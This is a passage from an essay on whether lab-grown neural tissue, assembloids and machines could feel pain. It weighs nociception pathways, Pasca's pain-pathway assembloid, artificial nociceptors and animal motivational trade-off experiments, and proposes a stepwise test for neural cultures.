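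One route to the brain passes through the parabrachial complex, a group of cells in the brainstem. According to van Strien and Hollmann, some of its neurons act as an alarm for many kinds of threat and connect to the amygdala, which is involved in fear. In *The parabrachial to central amygdala pathway is critical to injury-induced pain sensitization*, researchers silenced this connection in mice. Uninjured mice still responded normally to heat, cold, touch and pressure, but mice with injured nerves became hypersensitive only if the connection was working. Silencing it also reduced the time that mice injected with an irritant spent on pain-related behaviour in the later phase of their response. Normal reactions to a hot or sharp stimulus are therefore poor evidence that the circuits behind longer-lasting pain are working.

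Another route passes through the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, to the cortex. In the classical account, a lateral pathway to the somatosensory cortex registers the location and type of stimulus, a medial pathway to the cingulate cortex makes it unpleasant, and a posterior pathway to the insula registers its intensity. Van Strien and Hollmann consider this too simple, because pain often persists after large lesions along these pathways and no region of the brain deals only with pain. They describe pain as the product of activity across many regions, so nobody can identify a single point on the route where the feeling begins.

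The arrival of a signal in the brain isn't enough to establish pain either. *The Consciousness of Pain* notes that researchers have detected nociceptive signals in patients under anaesthesia, which shows that the signal can occur without pain. These patients have all three anatomical features, but they are not strictly a false positive for sentience, because they can feel pain when awake.

### Rebuilding the pathway in a dish

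A cortical culture like those in the CL1 fails at the first step because it has no nociceptors. *Neural Organoids* (2026) reports that current cortical organoids have neither nociceptors nor sensory integration. Brain tissue normally has no nociceptors, which is why surgeons can operate on the brain of an awake patient. The cortex registers a burnt finger only through signals from outside it, and a culture on an electrode array has no spinal cord or thalamus to supply them.

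Sergiu Pasca's laboratory at Stanford University has built a system that does much better on these criteria. In April 2025 his team reported in *Nature* that it had reconstructed the ascending sensory pathway from human cells. *By re-creating neural pathway in dish, Stanford Medicine research may speed pain treatment* (Goldman, 2025) describes how the team turned volunteers' skin cells into stem cells, and those into four kinds of organoid, which represented the dorsal root ganglion, the dorsal spinal cord, the thalamus and the somatosensory cortex. Each organoid was a little under 2.5 millimetres wide and contained close to a million cells. The team placed the four in a row, and about 100 days later they had fused into an assembloid roughly a centimetre long, and neurons from each had formed working connections with the next.

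Waves of activity began to pass spontaneously along the assembloid, from the sensory organoid through the spinal and thalamic ones to the cortex. Applying capsaicin to the sensory organoid set off waves immediately. *Decoding Pain*, a review of laboratory pain models, lists several other stimuli the team used, including light and the neurotransmitter glutamate. An older model, described in *Modelling skeletal pain harnessing tissue engineering*, covered only the beginning of the pathway. Ao and colleagues kept a spinal organoid with sensory neurons on a chip and obtained responses to capsaicin, mustard oil, heat and velvet ant venom.

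Pasca's team then altered SCN9A, the gene for a sodium channel called Nav1.7 that is abundant in pain-sensing neurons. Some mutations in this gene cause erythromelalgia, in which mild warmth produces burning pain, and others leave people unable to feel pain. Waves travelled through the assembloid more often when the sensory organoid had a hypersensitivity mutation. When the researchers instead disabled the channel, they were surprised to find that the sensory neurons still fired in response to a pain-inducing chemical, but the other organoids no longer fired with them in a coordinated wave.

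That last result separates two of the criteria, because the assembloid's sensory neurons still detected the chemical, and so it still had nociception, but its pathway to the cortex no longer worked properly. Since people without a working Nav1.7 channel feel no pain, pain may depend more on coordinated transmission than on the firing of nociceptors. But coordinated transmission can hardly be enough for pain if Pasca is right that the unaltered assembloid, which has it, feels nothing.

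Pasca and the outside experts agree that the assembloid feels nothing, but for different reasons. Pasca told Goldman that the signals would cause nothing unpleasant without further processing by other brain centres, which the assembloid lacks. Boise State Public Radio's *Pain pathway in a dish could aid search for new analgesic drugs* (2025) notes that humans have two major pathways that carry pain signals to the brain, while the assembloid has one. Kirsty Bannister, a pain neuroscientist at Imperial College London, told Sitaraman in *Neural Assembloids Recreate a Key Pain-Sensing Circuit in a Dish* that the assembloid cannot model the experience of pain, and would like to see it joined to the descending pathway from the brain to the spinal cord. Alta Charo, an emerita professor of law and bioethics at the University of Wisconsin, says in KIOS's *Brain organoids are helping researchers, but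 their use also creates unease* that there is no suffering if the pathway for emotional aversion doesn't exist.

The missing descending pathway is the weakest of these reasons. Sitaraman writes that it creates the feeling of pain, but van Strien and Hollmann describe descending pathways as a control that turns nociceptive signals up or down. Without that control, one would expect pain to be badly regulated, not absent. Charo's reason is better. On the classical account, the assembloid has the lateral pathway, which identifies a stimulus, but lacks the medial pathway, which makes the stimulus unpleasant.

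Her reason assumes that scientists know which circuits produce aversion, but the evidence is messier than the classical account suggests. If pain can survive the loss of large parts of the pathway, the absence of any single part is weak evidence that there is no pain. But those patients still have most of their brain, while the assembloid lacks nearly all of one. It also resembles an early stage of fetal development and has no blood vessels. It very probably feels no pain, and the strongest reason is how much is missing in total, though this reason weakens each time a laboratory adds another organoid.

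In *Ethics and Regulation of Human Brain Organoid Research*, Ishida, Kagan and colleagues (2026) similarly think that current organoids very probably lack the complexity for sentience, and they warn against confusing a response to a nociceptive stimulus with felt pain. But they also cite the assembloid as a reason to treat planning for sentience as more than speculation. They recommend particular attention to organoids that reproduce the brain's reward pathways, which they regard as necessary for suffering. Kagan works for Cortical Labs, which gives him a commercial interest here, though most of his co-authors are university ethicists and philosophers.

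The assembloid meets either one or three of the eight criteria for animals, depending on how strictly one reads the requirement for an integrating brain region. It has nociceptors, which satisfies one criterion. Its cortical organoid contains the right types of cell but receives input from only one sensory organoid, so it has no different senses to combine. On a strict reading, the assembloid therefore fails both this criterion and the one requiring a pathway to such a region, and one criterion is too few to support a finding of sentience in Birch and colleagues' scheme. On a generous reading it meets all three, which the scheme would grade as "substantial" evidence. It would also score higher on the pathway criterion than true crabs, which were rated only "low", because Pasca's team observed the signal reaching the cortical organoid.

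I doubt that anyone would conclude from this that the assembloid is a stronger candidate than a crab.

In an animal, nociceptors and pathways are part of a complete nervous system that evolved to use them. The assembloid has only the pathway, so the criterion loses most of its value as evidence.

### Sensors that copy a nociceptor

Engineers also build electronic nociceptors for robots and artificial skin. Unlike a simple pressure sensor, which registers every touch, an artificial nociceptor responds only to stimuli above a threshold and becomes more sensitive after a damaging one.

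One design uses a memristor, a component whose electrical resistance depends on the voltages it has recently received. This one has a thin insulating film containing silver between two electrodes. A heat or pressure sensor supplies a voltage that rises with the stimulus. A weak voltage has almost no effect, but a strong enough pulse draws silver atoms into a thread across the film, and current suddenly flows. When the voltage stops, the thread gradually breaks up. A second pulse can restore the current more easily if it arrives before the thread has gone. An extreme voltage leaves extra silver behind, after which weaker pulses trigger the device and strong ones produce more current.

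Software can do the same with one line of arithmetic:

output = gain × (stimulus − threshold), or zero below the threshold

In an invented example, a robot senses pressure on a scale from 0 to 100, with a threshold of 50 and a gain of 1. A press of 60 gives an output of 10, and a press of 40 gives nothing. Any press above 80 lowers the threshold to 30 and doubles the gain for an hour. During that hour, a press of 60 gives 60, which imitates hyperalgesia, and a press of 40 gives 20, which imitates allodynia. A working robot could use a rule like this to protect a damaged arm.

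The sensor's rule uses a threshold, as a smoke alarm does, and gives no reason to suspect a feeling. If the nociception criterion requires only a detector of damaging stimuli, the sensor meets it because an engineer copied that function. Sensitisation adds no evidence of feeling when changing two numbers can produce it, even though it looks more lifelike.

Living nociceptors are also available. *Formation and Long-Term Culture of hiPSC-Derived Sensory Nerve Organoids Using Microfluidic Devices* describes clusters of 100,000 human sensory neurons that grew bundles of nerve fibres over 6 millimetres long within 14 days. The neurons carried TRPV1 and responded to capsaicin, and the researchers suggest using them in bioengineered sensors. A robot with such a sensor would have human nociceptors, but might have only a computer to receive their signals.

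Nociceptors do little by themselves, as a treatment for arthritis illustrates. Live Science's *'Pain sponge' derived from stem cells could soak up pain signals* reports that researchers injected human sensory neurons into the arthritic knees of mice. The added neurons bind inflammatory substances before the mouse's own neurons can, and the researchers hope this will relieve pain, even though it leaves the knee with more pain-sensing neurons.

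### Distress that needs no nociceptor

A system with no nociceptors could still be in distress, because some kinds of pain do not depend on them. People can feel pain in an amputated limb, and a stroke that damages the brain's sensory pathways can cause lasting pain in a healthy arm. *Towards harmonizing the concepts and definitions of pain* adds conditions such as fibromyalgia, in which people have chronic pain without demonstrable bodily damage.

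Other forms of distress have different triggers. Breathlessness can become terrifying when carbon dioxide builds up in the blood, and the sensors that detect this buildup respond to blood chemistry, not injury. Fear can start with something a person sees or remembers. The parabrachial alarm neurons respond to many threats besides tissue damage, so a piece of tissue could in principle have a working alarm circuit without nociceptors.

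People with phantom pain grew up with nociceptors, so their pain may depend on circuits shaped by years of ordinary pain. If so, it is weak evidence about pain in a culture that never had any sensory input. This objection is much less convincing for distress in general, because people born without a working Nav1.7 channel have never felt ordinary pain and can still feel fear or grief. They do have whole brains and other senses, though, so their case shows only that distress doesn't require nociceptive pain, not that a cortical culture is likely to feel distress.

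The absence of nociceptors in a CL1 is almost no evidence about whether it is sentient. They are absent because technicians grew cortical neurons rather than sensory ones, a decision that would have been the same whether or not cortical cultures can feel. In an animal, their absence would be surprising and might deserve some weight as evidence against sentience, since an animal that could suffer from injury would benefit greatly from detecting it. The absence does rule out one route to distress in a CL1. Scratching or overheating the culture may kill cells, but there are no nociceptors to detect the damage, so any distress would have to arise in some other way.

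For the same reason, an assembloid without nociceptors could deserve more concern than Pasca's. Annie Kathuria's assembloid includes a brainstem organoid, and Birch treats a functioning brainstem that regulates arousal as grounds for precaution. It matters more whether that tissue contains anything like the parabrachial alarm circuit than whether it can detect capsaicin.

### When an engineer supplies the pulse

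Hybrid systems receive input through electrodes, which animals lack. A stimulus is usually defined as noxious if it damages tissue or threatens to. Too much current can injure neurons, but engineers choose pulses that the cells can withstand for months. An ordinary pulse in a CL1 is therefore not noxious in this sense, even when the software labels it "punishment".

The definition leaves out stimulation that enters a pain pathway after the nociceptor. In *A spinoparabrachial circuit defined by Tacr1 expression drives pain*, Barik, Sathyamurthy and colleagues (2021) activated a particular group of spinal neurons in mice. The mice showed a full range of pain-related behaviour directed at the matching part of the body, although nothing noxious had touched them. A pulse that damages no tissue can therefore probably cause an animal pain if it reaches the right neurons.

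The effect of a pulse depends on where it arrives and what those neurons connect to. In a living rat, an electrode in the spinal neurons that Barik and colleagues studied could cause pain, while one in the whisker area produces a phantom touch. In Pasca's assembloid, a pulse to the sensory organoid could imitate a nociceptor's signal, but the signal would end in an immature piece of cortex. In a cortical culture, the pulse excites the cells near the electrode, and no pathway marks it as a sign of damage.

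*Real-time sensing-integrated organoid-on-a-chip platforms* describes potentially sentient brain organoids as "fully awake" and forced to endure high-frequency stimulation without painkillers. It treats the precise decoding of their activity as proof of a basic consciousness. Decoding proves only that the activity carries information, as signals in a telephone cable also do. "Awake" implies a system that switches between sleep and waking, but a cortical organoid lacks the brainstem needed to control that switch.

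Some patterns of stimulation could still feel bad to a culture for reasons unrelated to damage, but a damage sensor would not help to find out. If engineers fitted the robot dog with artificial nociceptors and sent their output to the neurons as 40 pulses per second, the system would nominally gain a detector of harm and a pathway to living brain tissue. But the cells would receive exactly the same pulses that signalled food to the right or behind in the grid world.

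## Weighing harm against reward

An animal may detect damage without minding it, so researchers also measure how much it will give up to avoid the damage. A motivational trade-off is a flexible choice that weighs a harm against a reward, or one need against another. For example, a person might walk barefoot over hot sand to reach the sea. These experiments have done a lot to change opinions about crabs and insects, but they pose a problem for assessing machines because a programmer can reproduce the basic result in one line of code.

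### Trade-offs that the animal doesn't make

Many trade-offs in biology involve no weighing by the animal. Brown and Birch (2025), in *When and why are motivational trade-offs evidence of sentience?*, give the example of chickadees, whose populations in harsh climates seem to have evolved better spatial memory in exchange for less flexible thinking, though no individual bird chose one over the other.

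Parasitoid wasps are a harder case because their behaviour looks like a decision. They lay their eggs in hosts such as caterpillars or aphids, and have to time their move from one patch of hosts to another. A wasp that leaves too early gives up a good patch, and one that stays too long may miss a better one. Some species seem to follow a fixed rule rather than a growing urge to move on. Under this rule, the chance of leaving at any moment depends on how many hosts the wasp has met in the patch. The rule works well on average in the wasp's usual environment, but natural selection balanced the two risks over many generations, rather than the individual wasp weighing them.

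In a motivational trade-off, the animal itself represents the options and weighs them against each other when it chooses. Behaviour alone doesn't always show whether an animal is doing this or following a ready-made rule. Such a rule is less plausible when experimenters use a combination that the species can hardly have evolved to handle, such as coloured plastic squares that signal sugar and heat.

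### Rats in the cold

The physiologist Michel Cabanac and his colleagues studied trade-offs in the 1980s and 1990s. Cabanac (1991) describes rats that had two hours a day to eat ordinary chow in a warm shelter. Once a week they could also find much tastier food 16 metres away through a maze. On test days the air in the maze was −15 °C. The rats ran out for short meals and hurried back to the shelter between them. They took up to half of that day's nutrients in the cold, although some got frostbite on their ears and tails. For less tasty food they made only one or two trips. Hunger doesn't explain the trips, because the rats could have eaten chow in the warmth.

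Brown and Birch describe a later experiment by Balasko and Cabanac, in which thirsty rats crossed a tunnel to reach a drink. The experimenters varied the temperature of the tunnel and the amount of saccharin in the drink. Each increase in warmth or sweetness made the rats drink somewhat more, and the experimenters could use the results to predict how much a rat would drink at a new combination of the two. In older experiments with electric shocks and food, one factor stopped mattering when the other reached a certain level. A sudden switch could be one reflex overriding another, so a gradual trade-off is better evidence that an animal is weighing harm against reward.

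### Crabs under shock

Hermit crabs live in empty snail shells and very rarely leave one without another to move into. The biologist Robert Elwood and his colleagues gave them electric shocks inside their shells, increasing the voltage every two seconds. On average, crabs in a preferred type of shell left at 17.7 volts and crabs in a less preferred type left at 14.99 volts (Elwood 2025, *Changing priorities about protective shelters*). *A History of Pain Studies and Changing Attitudes to the Welfare of Crustaceans* adds that the type of shell did not affect the voltage at which the crabs first flinched. So the flinch looks like a reflex, but the decision to leave depended on the value of the shell.

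In another experiment, Elwood and a colleague added the smell of a predator to some crabs' water and raised the voltage in steps to a maximum of 25. Of the crabs that smelled the predator, 41% left their shells, compared with 80% of those that smelled a non-predator and 95% of those in plain water. Brown and Birch write that the predator's smell raised the voltage needed to drive crabs out, but Elwood reports no difference in voltage between the groups. The 25-volt limit may explain the discrepancy, because the most reluctant crabs never left and so would not count towards the average voltage at which crabs left.

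The hermit crabs made their choices while the shocks continued. Barr and Elwood (2024), in *Trade-Offs between Avoidance of Noxious Electric Shock and Avoidance of Bright Light*, tested whether shore crabs would weigh a remembered shock against bright light. Over twenty trials, some crabs received a shock of 6 or 12 volts whenever they entered a dark shelter, and the surrounding light was either dim or bright. In the last five trials, both the light and the strength of the earlier shocks affected whether the crabs went in. Elwood argues that a response based on memory can't be a reflex.

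Before this experiment, Birch and colleagues had graded true crabs, which include shore crabs, only "low" for trade-offs. Raising that grade to "high" would not change their overall verdict of "strong".

### Bees and hot feeders

*Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees* (Gibbons, Versace and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which bees chose between feeders of two colours. Feeders of one colour always contained a 40% sugar solution. Those of the other colour contained 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the group of bees. In the first stage, all the feeders were at room temperature. In the second, the researchers heated the feeders of the first colour to 55 °C, a harmful temperature.

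When both colours offered 40% sugar, the bees made 50% of their feeding visits to the first colour while it was cool and 30% once it was hot. The weaker the sugar in the cool feeders, the more they used the hot ones. They landed without feeding 2.45 times in the first foraging trip and 1.09 times in the last, apparently because they had learned what the colours or positions meant and no longer needed to sample each feeder.

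A follow-up with ten bees tested memory more directly. After training, the experimenters replaced the sugar solution with water and turned off the heat. The bees still avoided the colour that had been hot if both colours had offered 40% sugar, and preferred it if the alternative had offered only 10%. In *Reassessment confirms motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumble bees*, Gibbons, Versace and colleagues say these choices mirrored the earlier results because they did not differ significantly from them. With so few bees, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence of a match, and one of the four comparisons came fairly close to significance (P = 0.07).

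Jenny Read and Vivek Nityananda of Newcastle University reanalysed the main experiment in *Motivational trade-offs as evidence for sentience in bees* and found no support for its conclusions. They accept that the bees chose by learned colour. The dispute is about whether heat changed how strongly the bees responded to differences in sugar (a statistical interaction) or just made the hot feeders less attractive by a fixed amount. Both sides agree that a fixed reduction would not count as the flexible weighing that might indicate sentience.

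Gibbons and colleagues excluded nine of their 41 bees, mostly because they showed no clear preference for stronger sugar even without heat. They report a significant interaction both without those bees (P = 0.033, corrected from 0.039) and with them (P = 0.037). Their statistical model allows each bee to react differently to heat. Read and Nityananda's simpler model, which does not, yields no significant interaction with all 41 bees. The bees' reactions to heat varied greatly, which favours the more complex model, but its P values are all close to the usual cut-off of 0.05. Read and Nityananda (2026) also reject the revised analysis in *Revised models still do not show evidence for motivational trade-offs modulating nociception*. The experiment should be repeated with more bees before anyone relies heavily on the interaction.

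### Pleasure as a common currency

A rat may have to weigh cold against sweetness, though the two have no unit in common. Cabanac proposes that the rat compares how they feel, with pleasure and displeasure serving as a common currency.

He puts the idea in a simple inequality. Suppose a trip to the cold feeder raises the rat's pleasure in taste from a to A, and lowers its pleasure in temperature from B to b. The rat should go if:

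A + b > a + B

In an invented example, a rat's trip from its shelter to food raises taste from 0 to 6 and lowers comfort from 2 to −3. The total rises from 2 to 3, so the rat goes. If a blander food raises taste only to 4, the total falls to 1 and the rat stays.

Cabanac tested this on people, who can report their pleasure. Twelve volunteers played a video game for an hour and, every five minutes, rated how much they enjoyed it. In a separate session they rated their comfort while the room cooled from 25 °C to 7 °C. Cabanac then predicted how long each person would keep playing in a cooling room from the time when the two ratings added up to zero. The correlation between predicted and actual times was about 0.98, though people typically stayed a few minutes longer than predicted. Heart rate, blood pressure and body temperature didn't predict how long they stayed.

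This is good evidence that human choices follow felt pleasure in such cases, but weaker evidence that people use the feeling to compare options, because an unconscious process could assign the values and produce both the choice and the rating. Cabanac himself describes the adding up of pleasures as "hardly conscious". Any creature that chooses consistently will behave as if it had a common scale, but the scale doesn't have to be felt. Spurrett (2014), in *Philosophers should be interested in 'common currency' claims*, notes that researchers have proposed many different quantities as this scale, including biological fitness, pleasure and pain.

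### No demonstrated link to consciousness

Brown and Birch defend trade-offs as an indicator but take three objections seriously. The most general is that nobody has shown that weighing harm against reward requires consciousness. Defenders often point out that a trade-off can't be a simple reflex and needs central processing. Brown and Birch agree that this refutes the old view of insects as reflex machines. But the human brain also integrates a lot of information unconsciously, for example when the cerebellum controls posture, so a trade-off could involve central processing without any feeling.

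Biologists could help by checking whether species that make trade-offs also tend to have other suspected markers of sentience, such as learning to link events separated by a gap in time. Psychologists could compare how well people make trade-offs with and without awareness of what they are weighing. Brown and Birch are not sure that anyone has made this comparison. Crump and colleagues say they know of no unconscious trade-offs between injury and reward in people, but this is weaker evidence against such trade-offs than it sounds, because few researchers may have looked for them.

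The comparison would be difficult. Experimenters can hide a picture from someone's awareness, but they have no reliable way to hide a bad feeling while leaving its effects on choice intact, and some researchers doubt that unconscious feelings can exist. Brown and Birch conclude that scientists should keep the indicator while they investigate further. That seems reasonable, but it means a trade-off alone should raise the probability of sentience only modestly.

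### The same behaviour with 302 neurons

The nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has 302 neurons, also seems to balance danger against food. Experimenters put a harmful barrier, such as a band of copper or concentrated fructose, between a worm and the smell of diacetyl, which usually indicates food. The worm is more likely to cross if the smell is stronger, the barrier is weaker, or the worm hasn't eaten for a few hours. *Intestinal pathogens override hunger-driven decision-making via immune regulation of central serotonin signaling* reports that a gut infection can override the effect of hunger.

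Biologists have mapped every neuron in the worm, so they can trace how it makes this decision. A pair of neurons called AWA detects diacetyl and promotes forward movement. Another pair, ASH, detects the fructose and promotes reversal. Both signals reach neurons further along, sometimes a single one, and the stronger signal determines which way the worm moves. In some cases, two sensory neurons and one neuron that receives their signals are enough for the decision.

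Hunger works by changing the strength of the signals. In a well-fed worm, a neuron called RIM releases tyramine, a chemical messenger that makes ASH respond more strongly to the barrier (*Multimodal sensory processing in Caenorhabditis elegans*). Hunger weakens this loop, and it also makes AWA more sensitive to the smell of food. A simplified version of the rule is:

go forward if food signal > gain × barrier signal

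Suppose, using invented numbers, that the food signal is 6 and the barrier signal is 4. If the gain on the barrier signal is 2 in a well-fed worm, the barrier counts for 8 and the worm turns back. If hunger lowers the gain to 1, the barrier counts for 4 and the worm crosses. A calculation of this type explains the behaviour without assuming that the worm feels anything.

The worm may feel something anyway, and some researchers take the behaviour as a sign that it does. Brown and Birch would not drop an indicator just because a nematode meets it. They give more weight to the circuit behind the behaviour. The worm responds directly to chemicals and shows little sign of representing the food, the barrier or its own condition. A hermit crab, by contrast, combines a shell's size, weight, colour and fit with the type of predator nearby and the strength of a possible rival. It can judge some of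 these by sight, touch or memory. Brown and Birch conclude that the indicator should be a richer trade-off, like the crab's.

The neurobiologist Björn Brembs points out that once biologists knew the worm's circuit, they could explain its apparent weighing of hunger against drying out by a single inhibitory synapse. He describes a similar case in fruit flies, where rising dopamine gradually suppresses the neurons that detect threats as courtship progresses. A male that keeps courting despite danger may therefore no longer be registering the danger fully. Brembs warns that as researchers discover more circuits, they could explain away every behavioural criterion in the same way.

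Finding the mechanism of a choice doesn't by itself show that feeling is absent, because human decisions also depend on synapses and people still feel pain. The mechanism weakens the case for feeling only if it leaves nothing for feeling to explain, which is probably true of the worm's three neurons and weighted sum. Nobody has a comparable account of how a bee or a crab makes its choice, and some of the evidence for sentience in those animals could disappear if someone finds one.

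### Pain that gets in the way

Cabanac's theory implies that pain helps an animal to choose well. Brown, in a commentary on Crump and colleagues' framework, suspects that pain often hinders good choices because it takes up attention and makes it harder to consider anything else. Someone who has just stubbed a toe would struggle to compare the pain calmly with the importance of catching a train. A patient choosing between treatments would probably decide better after reading a scan than while in agony.

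In experiments, pain makes people worse at telling high tones from low ones and at judging whether a letter on a screen matches the one shown two letters earlier. People in pain also take more risks and give more weight to immediate rewards than to later ones. If feeling disrupts careful weighing, it seems strange to treat careful weighing as evidence of feeling.

Brown and Birch reply that pain may interfere with one way of making trade-offs and still be essential to another. People can deliberately weigh harms against benefits, but feelings can also push them directly towards one action. A rat drinking in the cold might keep going until the discomfort drives it away. This is still a trade-off, because the rat would stay longer for a sweeter drink. Deliberate reasoning probably evolved late, so crabs and insects may only be able to make trade-offs in this more direct way.

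The reply is plausible, but it makes the indicator harder to use. If sentience can both produce smooth weighing of harm against reward and disrupt it, almost any pattern of choice will be consistent with sentience. Brown and Birch address this by listing seven specific mechanisms that could produce a trade-off, four of which involve sentience.

| Mechanism | How it produces the trade-off | Involves sentience? |
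|---|---|---|
| Conscious deliberation | The animal considers its feelings along with other information and decides explicitly | Yes |
| Automatic affective competition | The animal feels, imagines or remembers several good and bad things at once, and the strongest determines what it does | Yes |
| Attention capture | Signals compete before they become conscious, and the one feeling that wins drives the action | Yes |
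| Affectively learned habits | Past feelings have trained the choice, which the animal can now make without feeling anything | Yes |
| Unconscious capture | Unfelt states suppress one another, as hunger does with the nematode's sensitivity to harm | No |
| Unconsciously learned habits | An unfelt reward signal has trained the choice | No |
| Fixed decision rule | Evolution has supplied a rule that balances costs and benefits, as in the parasitoid wasp | No |

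Several of these mechanisms may operate in the same animal, but they predict different behavior, at least in some situations. If pain works by capturing attention, it should disrupt an unrelated task, and more intense pain should disrupt it more. If remembered heat captures less attention than present heat, a bee standing on a hot feeder should need more sugar to stay than it needed to choose that feeder from memory. Brown and Birch warn against treating such predictions as universal, because people sometimes accept more pain now to avoid dreading a smaller pain later.

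The two kinds of learned habit are especially hard to separate because they can lead to exactly the same choices and differ only in whether the animal ever felt the signal that trained it. The same difficulty arises with any hybrid system that learns from stimulation.

### A trade-off in one line of code

Dawkins (2022), in *Unconscious humans, autonomous machines and the difficulty of knowing*, argues that simple machines could easily meet all eight of Crump and colleagues' criteria. For trade-offs, at least, this is easy to demonstrate. Suppose a small flying robot has to choose between the bees' feeders, and its controller gives each feeder a score:

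score = sugar percentage − 0.5 × (temperature − 25)

A feeder with 40% sugar at 55 °C scores 40 − 15 = 25. A feeder with 10% sugar at 25 °C scores 10, so the robot goes to the hot one. If the cool feeder has 30% sugar, it scores 30 and the robot goes there. The robot chooses the hot feeder when its reward is much better but not when it is only slightly better, which is roughly what the bees did.

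Real bees don't all make the same choice, so a more realistic controller would include some randomness. Suppose the log odds of choosing the 40% feeder are one tenth of the difference between the two scores. (The log odds are the logarithm of the chance of choosing it divided by the chance of not choosing it.) The robot would then choose as follows.

| Sugar in the other feeder | Chooses the 40% feeder when it is cool | Chooses the 40% feeder at 55 °C |
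|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 82% |
| 20% | 88% | 62% |
| 30% | 73% | 38% |
| 40% | 50% | 18% |

The exchange rate never changes, and each extra 10% of sugar in the other feeder lowers the log odds by exactly 1 in both columns. The percentages fall more slowly in the middle column than in the last only because a percentage has little room to change near 100. This difference makes heat seem to increase the robot's sensitivity to sugar. A graph of percentages can suggest an interaction that isn't there, which is one reason the argument about the bees depends so much on the choice of statistical model.

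A second line of code could add a real interaction, for instance by doubling the robot's sensitivity to differences in score whenever a feeder is hot. A third line could store the sugar and temperature last found at each colour, so that the robot would choose correctly among empty, unheated feeders. With these three lines, the robot would reproduce the main pattern in the bees' choices, the disputed interaction and the bees' memory test result.

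The robot's choices are not evidence of sentience, because its code fully explains them. Nobody programmed the bees, so a mechanism involving feeling could explain their behavior, as could the mechanisms without feeling in Brown and Birch's table.

### Who sets the exchange rate in a hybrid

The software in existing hybrid systems often sets how much harm a reward offsets. In Zhou and colleagues' grid world, one piece of food offsets ten collisions in the scoring. The cell culture doesn't set this ratio, and it receives only regular bursts or random stimulation, not the sizes of the scores. The cells would therefore have no information about how much either outcome was worth, even if the simulated agent risked a few collisions on its way to the food and appeared to be making a trade-off.

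A system can also learn an exchange rate in training, even if no programmer writes one into it. This is a serious worry with trade-off tests on language models, which have learned from huge amounts of text about how people weigh pain against reward. A decoder trained to maximise a combined score will similarly learn a rate.

Living animals with electrodes are much easier to assess. Rats will work for electrical stimulation of certain brain areas, and some of this stimulation stays rewarding however much they receive. An experimenter could therefore measure how many rewarding pulses it takes to get a rat to cross a cold tunnel at different temperatures. The rat would still decide how much cold to accept, even though equipment supplied the reward.

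A trade-off made by a neural culture or an organoid would be most informative if it had the features that Brown and Birch look for in animals and nobody had programmed it. The system should choose from memory, because a choice made during stimulation may be only two signals interacting, as in the nematode. It should combine several sources of information, including some it learned about separately. The threat of harm should also affect its attention, measured by how well it performs an unrelated task. The software must not contain a rate for trading harm against reward or train one into the decoder.

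In a test along these lines, a culture on an electrode array could control a choice between two simulated doors, each marked by a different pattern of pulses.

1. The experimenters fix the decoder before the test begins and never retrain it. The software opens the chosen door and delivers what is behind it, but doesn't add up a score.
2. They test each outcome separately. The culture has to learn to avoid a door that leads to irregular stimulation, and to choose one that leads to regular bursts. If it fails at either, it has nothing to weigh and the test stops.
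3. They combine the outcomes. One door always leads to one second of regular bursts. The other leads to between one and four seconds of regular bursts, followed by between zero and three seconds of irregular stimulation. That makes sixteen combinations. The experimenters estimate the culture's exchange rate from twelve of them and use it to predict its choices in the other four, as Balasko and Cabanac did with their rats.
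4. After a pause, they present the doors with nothing behind them. The culture should keep its preferences for a while without further stimulation.
5. They introduce a warning signal, which the culture has learned separately, to indicate that the irregular stimulation will last twice as long. The culture should change its choice the first time the warning appears with the doors.
6. They give the culture an unrelated task, such as telling two other pulse patterns apart, and present the warning while it responds. Its accuracy should fall further when the warning signals a longer period of irregular stimulation.

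The last step uses only the warning because the irregular pulses could physically drown out the other signals, which would look like distraction. Even the warning might interfere a little, so the experimenters should compare it with an equally strong signal that predicts nothing. They should also run the whole program with random spikes in place of the culture's activity, to check that the software doesn't produce the trade-off by itself.

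A culture that got no further than the third step would have done little that a nematode can't do with three neurons. Success at the fourth and fifth steps would make it more comparable to the bees, and success at all six would be hard to explain as a conflict between two signals. The culture might still have learned its choices from a reward signal it never felt, so this result would justify more concern but wouldn't establish distress. We would learn much less from failure, because a culture could be in distress and still be unable to learn which door leads to what.

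## Learning from unpleasant stimulation

The two-door test depends on learning, and learning to avoid harm is itself one of the eight criteria for animals. Experimenters have reported it in neural cultures more often than any other behavioural criterion. How much evidence of distress those reports provide depends on what kind of learning the cells did and whether the signal they learned from was unpleasant.

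### From fading responses to open-ended learning

Habituation, the simplest kind of learning, is not evidence of feeling, and neither is sensitisation, which is about as simple. In habituation, a response fades as a harmless stimulus repeats, as when someone who moves next to a railway stops noticing the trains. It doesn't require neurons, since the single-celled pond organism *Stentor* contracts less and less when tapped repeatedly. Sensitisation is a general increase in responsiveness. Even jellyfish show it, and the robot's pressure sensor described earlier imitated it by changing two numbers.

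In simple association, or classical conditioning, a neutral signal overlaps with a harmful stimulus until the signal alone triggers a response. *In Search of the Origins of Consciousness* discusses experiments in which people learned to fear images they had not consciously seen. Lau and his co-authors' objection to hidden images is weaker here because these people still learned.

An animal can also learn from the consequences of its own actions. Many psychologists call this instrumental or operant learning interchangeably, but Mason and Lavery, in *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?*, distinguish the two. They use "instrumental learning" only for changes in the form or timing of an innate response, such as bending a leg. In operant learning, the animal acquires an arbitrary new action, such as pressing a lever. Many different rewards and punishments can teach the same action, and each can teach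 many different actions.

Learning across a time gap is harder than simple association because the nervous system has to retain some trace of the signal until the harm begins. In 1998, Robert Clark and Larry Squire found that people learned to blink at a tone that ended before a puff of air only if they had noticed that the tone predicted the puff. In reversal learning, a safe signal and a dangerous one swap meanings, and the animal has to override what it learned.

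The biologists Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka put a more demanding ability, unlimited associative learning, at the top of the scale. In *The Transition to Minimal Consciousness through the Evolution of Associative Learning*, they define it as the ability to learn a practically limitless number of associations among stimuli, and a practically limitless number of actions through reward or punishment. An animal with this ability can learn about a whole pattern, such as a particular song, rather than a single tone. According to *Consciousness*, a 2025 restatement of the idea, it can also keep a percept in mind after the stimulus has gone and revise the value it gives something when circumstances change.

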